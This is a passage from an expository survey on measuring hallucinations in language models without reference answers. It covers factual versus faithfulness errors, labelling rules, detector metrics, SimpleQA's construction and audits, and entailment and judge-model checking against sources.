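# Measuring hallucinations in language models without reference answers

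## What counts as a hallucination and what counts as a reference

A large language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. Researchers use the word "hallucinations" for statements in its output that are false or that have no support in the document the model had to work from. They usually measure how often hallucinations occur by asking a model questions and comparing its replies with gold answers, which people fixed in advance. Gold answers are easy to find for quiz questions but scarce for almost everything else. For example, a meeting that ended ten minutes ago has no correct summary on file to compare with the model's. Reference-free measurement tries to find and count hallucinations without gold answers. It depends on what "hallucination" and "reference" mean, and the research literature defines both terms somewhat inconsistently.

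A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the training text. The model learns to write fluently because grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur constantly, but many individual facts follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that, in a simplified setting, a freshly pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no mistakes.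 Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

Later stages of training reduce the hallucination rate, but most popular tests score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. In an earlier version of the analysis in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

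### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

A claim is one checkable statement within an answer. A factual error is a false claim about the world. The source is the text a model is given to work from, such as a document to summarise, and a faithfulness error is a claim that the source contradicts or does not support. Recent surveys, including *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still divide hallucinations into these two types.

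A claim can be unfaithful to its source without being false, and vice versa. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers "Paris, France", it makes a faithfulness error even though the Games were in Paris. The answer "Mars" would be faithful to the document but factually wrong.

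There are two kinds of faithfulness error. An answer can contradict its source, or it can add something the source does not mention. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew an early version of this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, using one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article was about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A summary of it referred to "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", wrongly joining a name and an office that both appeared in the article. They called this an intrinsic hallucination. Another summary dated the election to 2016. This was an extrinsic hallucination because the article did not give the date, even though the date was correct.

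Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions that improved a summary, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their data were erroneous. That figure explains the habit of counting every addition as an error, which was rarely wrong for the systems they tested. Those systems are long obsolete, but the habit has outlasted them, and it mislabels most additions when a model's additions are mostly true.

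The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have since changed. Bang and colleagues redefine an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. By their definition, a model with training data ending in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games host after the Paris Games. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates hallucination from factuality, on the grounds that factuality needs an outside authority while hallucination can be defined by the evidence the model was supposed to use. This distinction has some merit as an account of causes, but defining hallucination by training data makes it awkward to measure, because people outside a laboratory can seldom inspect that data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in. "Contradiction" and "addition"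 are plainer words, and they keep their meaning whichever text the evaluator compares the answer with.

It is also often unclear whether expressions of doubt count as hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors it surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work. The distinction affects the measured error rate. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 30, its error rate is 10% of all questions or 14% of those it attempted, but counting refusals as errors raises the rate to 40% of all questions.

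### Two labelling rules

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give the cleanest statement of what is at stake in choosing between the two kinds of error. They write down two rules for labelling an answer $a$ against a reference $R$, where 1 means "hallucinated":

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = 1 \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

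$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R) = 1 \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and false}$$

The symbol $\models$ stands for entailment. $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough support to conclude $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that it contradicts $c$. Under the faithfulness rule, an output is a hallucination if any of its claims lacks support in the reference. Under the factual rule, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific, checkable detail (a name, date or number) that is untrue.

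Take the question "When was the Eiffel Tower completed?" with the gold answer "1889", and four possible replies.

| Reply | Faithfulness rule | Factual rule |
|---|---|---|
| "1889" | 0 | 0 |
| "1889, in time for that year's World's Fair in Paris" | 1 | 0 |
| "1889, after ten years of construction" | 1 | 1 |
| "1899" | 1 | 1 |

The reply that gives only the correct year matches the gold answer and passes both rules. "1899" contradicts the gold answer and fails both. The reply about ten years of construction fails the faithfulness rule because the gold answer does not support that detail, and it fails the factual rule because the detail is untrue (construction took a little over two years). The two rules give different results only for the World's Fair reply. The gold answer is a single year and cannot support a statement about a fair, so the faithfulness rule marks a true and rather helpful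 reply as a hallucination.

If the reference is correct, the faithfulness rule flags every answer that the factual rule flags, because a correct reference cannot support a false claim. The faithfulness rule also flags every answer whose only fault is an addition that is true or too vague to check. If 20 answers in 100 contain a false claim and another 30 only add true details that the reference lacks, the hallucination rate is 20% under the factual rule and 50% under the faithfulness rule. Valjakka and colleagues measured this effect on 900 human-labelled answers.

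The example also shows that a gold answer is not enough to apply the factual rule. The answer "1889" doesn't include how long construction took, so an annotator has to look it up. Valjakka and colleagues allowed their annotators to consult Wikipedia and other public sources when the gold answer didn't settle a detail. Even under the factual rule, a true answer scores 1 if it conflicts with a mistaken gold answer.

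*HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses a different rule. It instructs annotators to label an otherwise sound answer "no hallucination" even if it contains some inaccurate information, and to record the inaccurate words separately. The reply about ten years of construction would apparently pass under this rule. The right rule depends on the task. A summary of a contract should contain only what is in the contract, so the faithfulness rule is appropriate there. Valjakka and colleagues accept that rule for summarisation and for answers based on supplied documents. The faithfulness rule is hard to defend for a trivia question with a one-word gold answer.

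### Gold answers, sources and retrieved evidence

Both rules compare an answer with a reference $R$, but researchers use the word "reference" for three different things. A gold answer is available only to the evaluator. A source is text in the model's prompt. Retrieved evidence here means text that the evaluator searches for after the model has answered. The same Wikipedia paragraph could be any of the three, depending on how it is used. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches passages and gives them to the model before it answers, so those passages are a source.

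*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "reference" for both gold answers and sources. Its program breaks a response into claims and compares each with a reference. When the model answers from memory, the reference is a passage that annotators had marked as containing the answer, so it serves as a gold answer. When the model receives web pages or a text to summarise, the reference is that source material. The program labels each claim as entailment (the reference supports the claim), contradiction, or neutral (the reference does not settle it). The neutral label separates additions from contradictions, which a yes-or-no verdict would merge.

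The meaning of "reference-free" also varies. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) classes as reference-based any method that checks claims against a body of evidence, and reserves "reference-free" for methods that look for inconsistency among a model's own outputs. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) likewise sorts the six detectors it tests into reference-based and reference-free. *HalluPeer* (2026) contrasts methods that operate without gold references with methods that judge an answer against source documents or retrieved passages.

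It is useful to define a reference as a gold answer, because someone has to do the work of preparing one for each question before the model replies. Methods that don't use gold answers fall into three grades, depending on what else the evaluator has.

| Grade | What the evaluator compares the answer with | What a flag means |
|---|---|---|
| With a source | The text the model received | The source contradicts or does not support the claim |
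| With evidence found afterwards | Passages retrieved to check the claim | The evidence contradicts the claim, or offers it no support |
| With models and their outputs alone | Repeated answers, internal signals, or another model's verdict | The answer has a feature that tends to accompany error |

The grades differ in what they measure as well as in how much material the evaluator has. Checking a summary against its source shows whether it is faithful but not whether it is true, so a summary that accurately repeats the Mars document passes. Checking a claim against later evidence can show whether it is true, to the extent that the evidence is sound and covers the claim. With neither a source nor later evidence, the evaluator must rely on symptoms such as inconsistent answers. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday, so at least two were wrong. If it had given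 the same wrong date each time, comparing its answers would not have revealed the error.

### Rates and measures of detector quality

A detector is any procedure that flags or scores an answer, a claim or a token as a likely hallucination. Many detectors don't use gold answers, but researchers still need labels to test how well they work. Valjakka and colleagues point out that studies of reference-free detectors commonly build those labels from gold answers. Any weakness in the labels affects every figure below.

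The goal is to estimate a hallucination rate, which is meaningless unless it is clear what it is a share of. A claim-level rate is the share of claims that contain an error, and a response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error. Suppose 100 answers contain ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are false. The claim-level rate is 5%. The response-level rate is 50% if each false claim is in a different answer, and 5% if all of them are in five answers.

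The hallucination rate also depends on the averaging method. Hu and colleagues compute the share of contradicted claims within each response and then average over responses, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. If a two-claim answer and a fifty-claim answer each contain one contradicted claim, their method gives 26%, while pooling all 52 claims gives under 4%. In their tests of seven models, now several generations old, the averaged rate fell from 25% when models answered from memory to 13% with retrieved web pages and 6% with an accurate source. Claim-level rates also depend on how a method divides text into claims, since "In time for that year's World's Fair in Paris" could count as one claim or three.

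We use one invented example throughout to illustrate detector quality. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 contain a hallucination and 900 do not. The detector flags 80 of the answers with hallucinations and 90 of those without.

Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound answers that it does not flag, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Some papers report the complements, a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. More than half the flags are wrong despite the 90% specificity, because sound answers outnumber hallucinations nine to one. Papers also commonly report balanced accuracy, which is the mean of sensitivity and specificity (85%), and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity (0.59).

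All of these measures require a yes-or-no flag, but many detectors produce a score, and the flag then depends on where someone sets the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold to be chosen. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a more suspect score than a randomly chosen sound answer, with ties counting half. If two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4 and three sound answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the hallucination has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still give no indication of where to set the threshold or how many answers are wrong.

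Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels, whether they come from two people or from a person and a detector, after allowing for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each party kept its own overall rate of flagging but assigned the flags at random. Valjakka and colleagues had two annotators label the same 300 answers. The annotators agreed on 271 of them, or 90.3%. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa was 0.808.

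Correcting for chance agreement matters most when hallucinations are rare. In the invented case, 100 of the 1,000 answers are hallucinations. The detector catches 80 of them and agrees with the true labels on 890 answers, or 89%. A detector that never flags anything would agree on 900, or 90%, so its raw agreement is slightly higher. But chance accounts for all of that 90%, so its kappa is 0, compared with 0.53 for the first detector.

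## What reference answers cost and where they go wrong

The usual reasons for measuring hallucinations without reference answers are that the answers cost money to write and the people who write them make mistakes. Both reasons are sound up to a point. SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, is a good case for judging how far they hold, because OpenAI explained how it built the benchmark and researchers at Google later checked it for faults.

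### How SimpleQA's makers built it

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators wrote each question together with its answer and a link to a web page that supported the answer. Every question needed a single, indisputable answer that would not change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so the annotator had to ask for the city or the company. A question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. The annotator also read four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong.

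ChatGPT then screened the questions for faults such as missing units or multiple answers, and the writers revised the questions it flagged. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and judged whether the question had a single answer that wouldn't change over time. The makers dropped a question if the two answers differed, if the second annotator objected to it, or if all the supporting pages came from the same website.

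The makers gave 1,000 random questions to a third annotator to estimate how many errors remained. An automatic grader marked 56 of this annotator's answers wrong. The makers read those answers and attributed 15 to mistakes by the grader and 13 to the annotator, who had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 revealed real faults in the benchmark, so the makers estimated its error rate at about 3%. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, but reputable websites give different dates.

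This check can't find a mistake that all three annotators share. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions, and three annotators who read the same incorrect page will give the same wrong answer. Requiring a second website helps only if that website didn't copy the first. The 3% is therefore probably an underestimate, although it also includes questions that are only ambiguous.

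### What a second look found

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the SimpleQA benchmark to 1,000 questions, mostly for reasons unrelated to wrong reference answers.

| Reason for removal | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Too similar to another question | 431 | 2,664 |
| Source website restricts AI companies' crawlers | 809 | 1,855 |
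| Too many questions of the same type or topic | 637 | 1,218 |
| Sources conflict, or the question is ambiguous | 145 | 1,073 |
| Too easy | 73 | 1,000 |

For instance, the original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Only the 145 questions removed for conflict or ambiguity are relevant to the quality of the reference answers. They make up 12% of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, four times the makers' own estimate.

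The two figures are compatible, partly because sources can conflict even when the gold answer is right. Also, in the earlier steps Haas and colleagues preferred to keep questions that three leading models had all answered wrongly, and good models will appear to miss questions whose gold answers are wrong. Selecting harder questions this way therefore tends to raise the share of wrong gold answers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 gold answers are wrong, and all three models miss 40% of the sound questions and 95% of the faulty ones. Keeping only the questions that all three missed leaves 388 sound questions and about 28 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 3% to nearly 7%. The original rule that at least one OpenAI model had to fail would have had a similar, weaker effect.

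Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0% on SimpleQA before Haas and colleagues dealt with the conflicting sources and 58.4% afterwards, with no change to the model. This headline score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The last 1.9 points of the gain came from accepting a range of values for numerical answers. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, with the gold answer 2,111,578. A model answered 2,111,532, and the old grader marked it wrong. The new key accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. It requires an exact match for counts up to 50, and allows errors of roughly 1% for medium-sized quantities and 5% for large ones. These tolerances are sensible, but they depend on someone's judgment of how wrong an answer may be.

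Other audits have produced very different error rates, mostly because they looked at different samples. *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark of conversational memory, started with 100 questions, 70 of them from a group that had failed an earlier check, and the gold answer was correct for 69%. The released benchmark leaves out most of the questions that failed, and an estimated 97.8% of its gold answers are correct. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audits cybersecurity benchmarks, but only the questions on which at least half of the models chose the same non-gold answer. An automated verifier judged the gold answer wrong for 23.8% of roughly 1,000 such questions, which is weak evidence about the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit of fourteen Arabic benchmarks that removed at most 3.1% of the items from any one of them. An error rate of 2% or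 3% seems typical of a carefully made benchmark.

Some of the remaining faults have no correct fix. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examines benchmarks in which each label records whether a text supports a claim. Annotators reviewed the labels that an automatic screen had flagged as doubtful, and agreed with each other on only 52.4% of them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds a group of questions with no stable best answer. It also traces errors from older benchmarks, such as the school mathematics set GSM8K, into newer ones whose makers had assumed the old labels were correct.

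A 3% error rate in the reference answers hardly matters when the best model scores 55%, but it matters a great deal when scores are close to 100%. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on their questions when models can search the web. If a model is right 99% of the time and 3% of the reference answers are wrong, most of its apparent hallucinations are correct answers marked against a wrong reference.

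### The cost argument

In *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2024) propose FEWL, a metric that scores an answer by comparing it with other models' answers. They put the cost of a human evaluator at over $16 an hour, and the cost of scoring 1,000 answers with FEWL at under $0.30.

If a person takes two minutes to write a gold answer, 1,000 answers take just over 33 hours and cost about $533, nearly 1,800 times the price of FEWL.

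Two minutes is optimistic for a dataset like SimpleQA, where one person has to find a fact, write the question and read four model answers, and another has to research the answer from scratch. At fifteen minutes of combined work per question, 1,000 questions cost $4,000. Specialist subjects cost more. If a cardiologist charged $150 an hour and needed twenty minutes for each answer, 1,000 questions would cost $50,000. These rates and times are illustrative, but they show that the subject and the procedure can change the cost a hundredfold.

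The comparison also leaves out that a gold answer costs money only once and can then be used to test every model. If fifty models are tested on the same 1,000 questions, the $533 comes to less than $11 per model. Gold answers still require automatic scoring, because a program has to compare each reply with the gold answer. SimpleQA uses ChatGPT for this. On a fixed benchmark of easily researched questions, doing without gold answers saves a few hundred or a few thousand dollars in total, which is a weak reason to accept a less reliable measurement.

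In live use, people keep asking new questions, so few gold answers can be reused. Writing them for a million replies a day would take over 33,000 hours of work and cost about $533,000 daily, compared with $300 for FEWL at its quoted price. A random sample of replies is enough to estimate an error rate. But a system that warns users about individual answers has to score every one within seconds, and people can't write gold answers that quickly, whatever the budget.

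Reference-free methods also require paying people to check whether they work. Valjakka and colleagues, for example, collected 1,200 human labels to assess automatic labellers. At two minutes per label and $16 an hour, those labels would cost $640, which is more than the 1,000 gold answers.

Gold answers also need to be kept up to date. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the gold answers to time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks with answers that a program found online in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% no longer matched. On 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini gave the up-to-date answer and was marked wrong.

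These percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions, and they are probably too high. When people checked the program's answers, they found that about 90% reflected the evidence it had retrieved, so some of the mismatches are the program's own mistakes. The 64% comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and it is hard to believe that the true answer to nearly two thirds of its time-sensitive questions has flipped since 2019. The problem is still real, and it is worse in fields where authorities revise their advice. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audits 606 claims that an automatic verifier had rejected as contradicting a set of heart-disease guidelines, and reports that 37 of them followed a different edition.

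SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers could change over time or that have more than one correct answer. This keeps the answer key reliable, but the benchmark then can't measure how often a model is wrong about current events, or in a long explanation that could reasonably take many forms. SimpleQA leaves open whether models that do well on short questions also write accurate long answers. For most of what people ask a model to do, a gold answer is hard to write because no single answer is the correct one.

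### Moving the judgement elsewhere

Anyone who writes a gold answer has to choose one wording and one level of detail as correct. Reference-free measurement removes this choice, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as an error. That decision goes into the grading instructions, where it is easier to overlook, so the measurement can sound more objective than it is.

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the instructions matter. They drew 300 questions from the benchmarks TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered all 300. One annotator labelled the 900 answers by the factual rule, under which a true addition to the gold answer is not a hallucination, and found hallucinations in 45% of Llama's answers, 38% of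 Gemma's and 51% of Mistral's. A second annotator largely agreed with these labels (the kappa of 0.808 given earlier).

They then compared the first annotator's labels with those of several automatic labellers. This comparison isolates the effect of the criterion, but it doesn't test reference-free scoring, because the automatic labellers all had the gold answers.

The oldest labellers are lexical overlap scores, which count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer has $m$ and the gold answer has $n$, the score is

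$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Researchers commonly treat an answer as a hallucination if its word-overlap score (F1) against the reference answer is below 0.3. If the reference answer for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed is "1889", the true reply "1889, in time for that year's World's Fair in Paris" shares one of its ten words with the reference and scores 2/11, or 0.18. The false reply "1889, after ten years of construction" scores 2/7, or 0.29, because it is shorter. A threshold of 0.3 flags both replies, and a threshold of 0.25 flags only the true one. Overlap can also hide an error. If the reference answer is "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", a reply that changes only the year to 1899 scores 0.83.

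BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words instead of the words themselves, so it can give credit for a paraphrase. Strict entailment uses a model trained to recognise entailment, and flags an answer unless the gold answer probably entails all of it. Seven judge models were each run with a prompt stating the faithfulness rule, and then with one stating the factual rule. The table gives each labeller's kappa with the human labels. For the judge models, the first number is for the faithfulness prompt and the second for the factual prompt.

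| Labeller | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.385 |
| BERTScore | 0.318 | 0.486 | 0.394 |
| Strict entailment | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
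| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

GPT-5.4 shows the effect most clearly. It flagged 81% of Llama's answers under the faithfulness prompt and 47% under the factual prompt, close to the annotator's 45%. Under the faithfulness prompt, it also flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the annotator had passed. The model, questions, answers and gold answers were the same each time, so the difference in hallucination rates came from the prompt.

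Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed between the same two prompts. The faithfulness prompt tells the judge to flag anything the gold answer doesn't support, so GPT-5.4's low agreement may only mean that it followed the instruction literally while Claude applied it leniently. The experiment doesn't settle this. Either way, a judge model's capability doesn't predict which definition of hallucination it will apply. Small judges had the further problem of missing hallucinations. Llama-3-8B passed six simple checks of whether it understood the factual prompt, but then missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers.

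The factual prompt was also longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, which could have explained the improvement. To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each and gave all four to GPT-5-mini. Over the 900 answers, the short and structured factual prompts reached kappas of 0.714 and 0.739, and the short and structured faithfulness prompts reached 0.409 and 0.305. The improvement therefore came from the definition, since adding structure barely changed agreement for the factual prompt and lowered it for the faithfulness prompt.

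In another test, they removed the elaborations from answers and applied the faithfulness prompt again. It wrongly flagged 23.2% of sound answers, down from 52.9%. Forty-five sound answers were no longer flagged, and four were newly flagged. True additions therefore account for more than half of the false alarms, but a substantial share has some other cause.

The annotators applied the factual rule, so a prompt that states the same rule should agree with them more often, even if it isn't better in general. Labels based on the faithfulness rule might well have reversed the result. The answers were also short by current standards, and agreement fell as they got longer. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

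The lexical scores did poorly even after Valjakka and colleagues tuned the thresholds. The best thresholds for ROUGE-L were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3, and at that level it mostly missed hallucinations. At 0.3, it instead flags many correct answers as hallucinations. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three annotators labelled 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and a judge model disagreed. Both methods caught 95.7% of the hallucinations, but only 40% of ROUGE-L's flags were correct, compared with 74% of the judge's. Choosing the answers this way exaggerates the difference. Still, *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six groups of metrics on the output of 37 models and also found that the metrics often failed to match human judgement. GPT-4 as a judge did best overall.

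These faults carry over into research on reference-free detectors, because researchers have often used ROUGE-L to decide which answers a detector should have flagged. *The Illusion of Progress* compares detectors' scores under ROUGE-L with their scores when a judge model supplied the labels. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model's words were under its own predictions. On Mistral's answers to one set of questions, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, not far above chance. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but it divides by the lower figure. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. On a Llama model's answers, several detectors held steady or improved slightly. ROUGE-L's penalty on long answers partly explains the drops, because it gives a detector that merely responds to length credit for finding hallucinations.

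### What a gold answer buys

A gold answer gives a target that doesn't depend on what models answer. The cybersecurity audit covered questions on which at least half of the models gave the same non-gold answer, and its automated verifier found that the gold answer was right in 65% of those it checked. A method that treats agreement between models as a sign of truth would tend to mark these shared errors as correct. People checked only 50 of the verifier's verdicts, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

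Gold answers also make comparisons repeatable. Two models tested a year apart can answer the same questions and be graded against the same key. A wrong entry in the key usually affects both scores equally, so it distorts the models' ranking less than their error rates. Matching a reply to one short answer leaves the grader little room for interpretation. SimpleQA's developers read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades. Scores are comparable only while the key and grading rules stay fixed, since corrections alone raised Gemini's score by over four points.

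Completeness is the hardest thing to check without reference answers. The grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified class "Malia" as an incorrect answer to a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children, because it leaves out Sasha. A method that only checks for false claims would pass that answer, since it contains none. Similarly, a meeting summary can be accurate in every sentence but omit the only decision made. To penalise that omission, someone has to decide what the summary should have contained, which is most of the work of writing a gold answer.

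## Checking an answer against the source it was given

When a model summarises a document or answers from retrieved passages, the evaluator can check each claim against that text. A faithful summary of a false document will still pass. The hard part is getting a program to decide whether a long text supports a short claim.

Here is an invented source of four sentences:

> (A) The Harrow Street library opened in 1962. (B) The council closed it in March 2021 to repair the roof. (C) It reopened in September 2022 with a new children's room. (D) The repairs cost £1.4 million, of which the council paid £900,000 and a charity paid the rest.

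A model's summary makes five statements. The last column gives invented scores from an entailment classifier, which the next part explains.

| Statement | Support in the source | Best score against one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The library opened in 1962. | Stated in A | 0.98 |
| 2. The library stayed closed for eighteen months. | Follows from the dates in B and C | 0.15 |
| 3. The charity paid £500,000. | Follows from D by subtraction | 0.60 |
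| 4. The council paid £1.4 million. | Contradicts D | 0.05 |
| 5. The children's room is on the ground floor. | None | 0.12 |

Most readers would object only to statements 4 and 5. Statements 2 and 3 are not stated in the source, but anyone can work them out from it.

### Entailment and question answering

An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. One can check a summary by using the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. In 2019, Tobias Falke and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the standard entailment datasets did poorly at checking summaries. Those datasets mostly pair short texts, and a news article is far longer than any premise in them.

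SummaC, which Philippe Laban and colleagues published in 2022, gets round this by splitting both texts into sentences. It scores every summary sentence against every source sentence, keeps the best score for each summary sentence, and averages the results. If the source has sentences $s_i$, the summary has $n$ sentences $a_j$, and $e$ is the classifier's score, then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \; e(s_i, a_j)$$

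Each comparison now resembles the short pairs in the classifier's training data. In the library example, the average score is 0.38. Some versions use the lowest score, here 0.05, instead of the average, so that one low-scoring sentence is enough to give the whole summary a low score.

*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) measured how much the splitting matters. It tested detectors that run on a laptop, using 2,000 examples each of question answering, dialogue and summarisation from HaluEval, a dataset in which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated versions. The entailment classifier processed only the first 800 characters of each source. Its AUROC was 0.795 on question answering and 0.713 on dialogue, but only 0.567 on summaries. The documents behind the summaries had a median length of 3,458 characters, so the cutoff excluded about three quarters of a typical one.

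Giving the classifier 1,600 characters raised the AUROC on summaries to 0.629. At 3,200 characters it fell to 0.577, because the input exceeded the classifier's configured length. Faujdar and Kadvani then copied SummaC's approach, scoring each summary sentence against successive 800-character chunks of the document. With the same classifier, averaging the scores gave an AUROC of 0.683, which is still poor, and taking the lowest score gave 0.633. The method needs about twenty times as many classifier runs and takes roughly five seconds per summary on their laptop.

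The better results on question answering are also somewhat suspect. ROUGE-L, which only counts shared words, reached 0.817 and beat the entailment classifier by treating *more* overlap with the source as a sign of hallucination. ChatGPT wrote the false answers to sound plausible, and they apparently borrowed more of the source's wording than the true answers, some of which were just a name or number. A detector can score well on such data by recognising how ChatGPT writes false answers, which is little help in detecting errors that models make by accident.

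QAGS, which Alex Wang, Kyunghyun Cho and Mike Lewis published in 2020, uses question answering instead of an entailment judgement. One model writes questions about details in the summary. Another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the score is the average word overlap between the two answers. The question "How much did the council pay?" gets the answer "£1.4 million" from the library summary and "£900,000" from the source, which exposes the error in statement 4. The method fails if no question covers the wrong detail, or if two correct answers use different words. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, list question answering among the early approaches but leave it out of their comparison of leading detectors.

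### Trained checkers and judge models

Later checkers were trained directly for the task. AlignScore (2023) was trained on several tasks that all involve how well two texts agree in meaning, and it compares claims with larger chunks of the source. Human-labelled hallucinations were scarce, so MiniCheck (2024) used GPT-4 to write synthetic ones for training. The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) comes from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation software. The first version was a cross-encoder, a model that processes both texts together and outputs one score. HHEM scores run from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support), and Vectara treats anything below 0.5 as a hallucination.

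General-purpose language models have since taken over much of this work as judge models. RAGAS, by Shahul Es and colleagues, is the best-known recipe. A language model first breaks the answer into statements, then decides for each one whether the source supports it. The score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported statements}}{\text{all statements}}$$

The library summary scores 3/5, or 60%, if the judge accepts simple arithmetic, but 20% if the judge requires explicit support, because only statement 1 then passes. Padding the summary with five more trivially correct statements would raise the 60% to 80% without removing either error.

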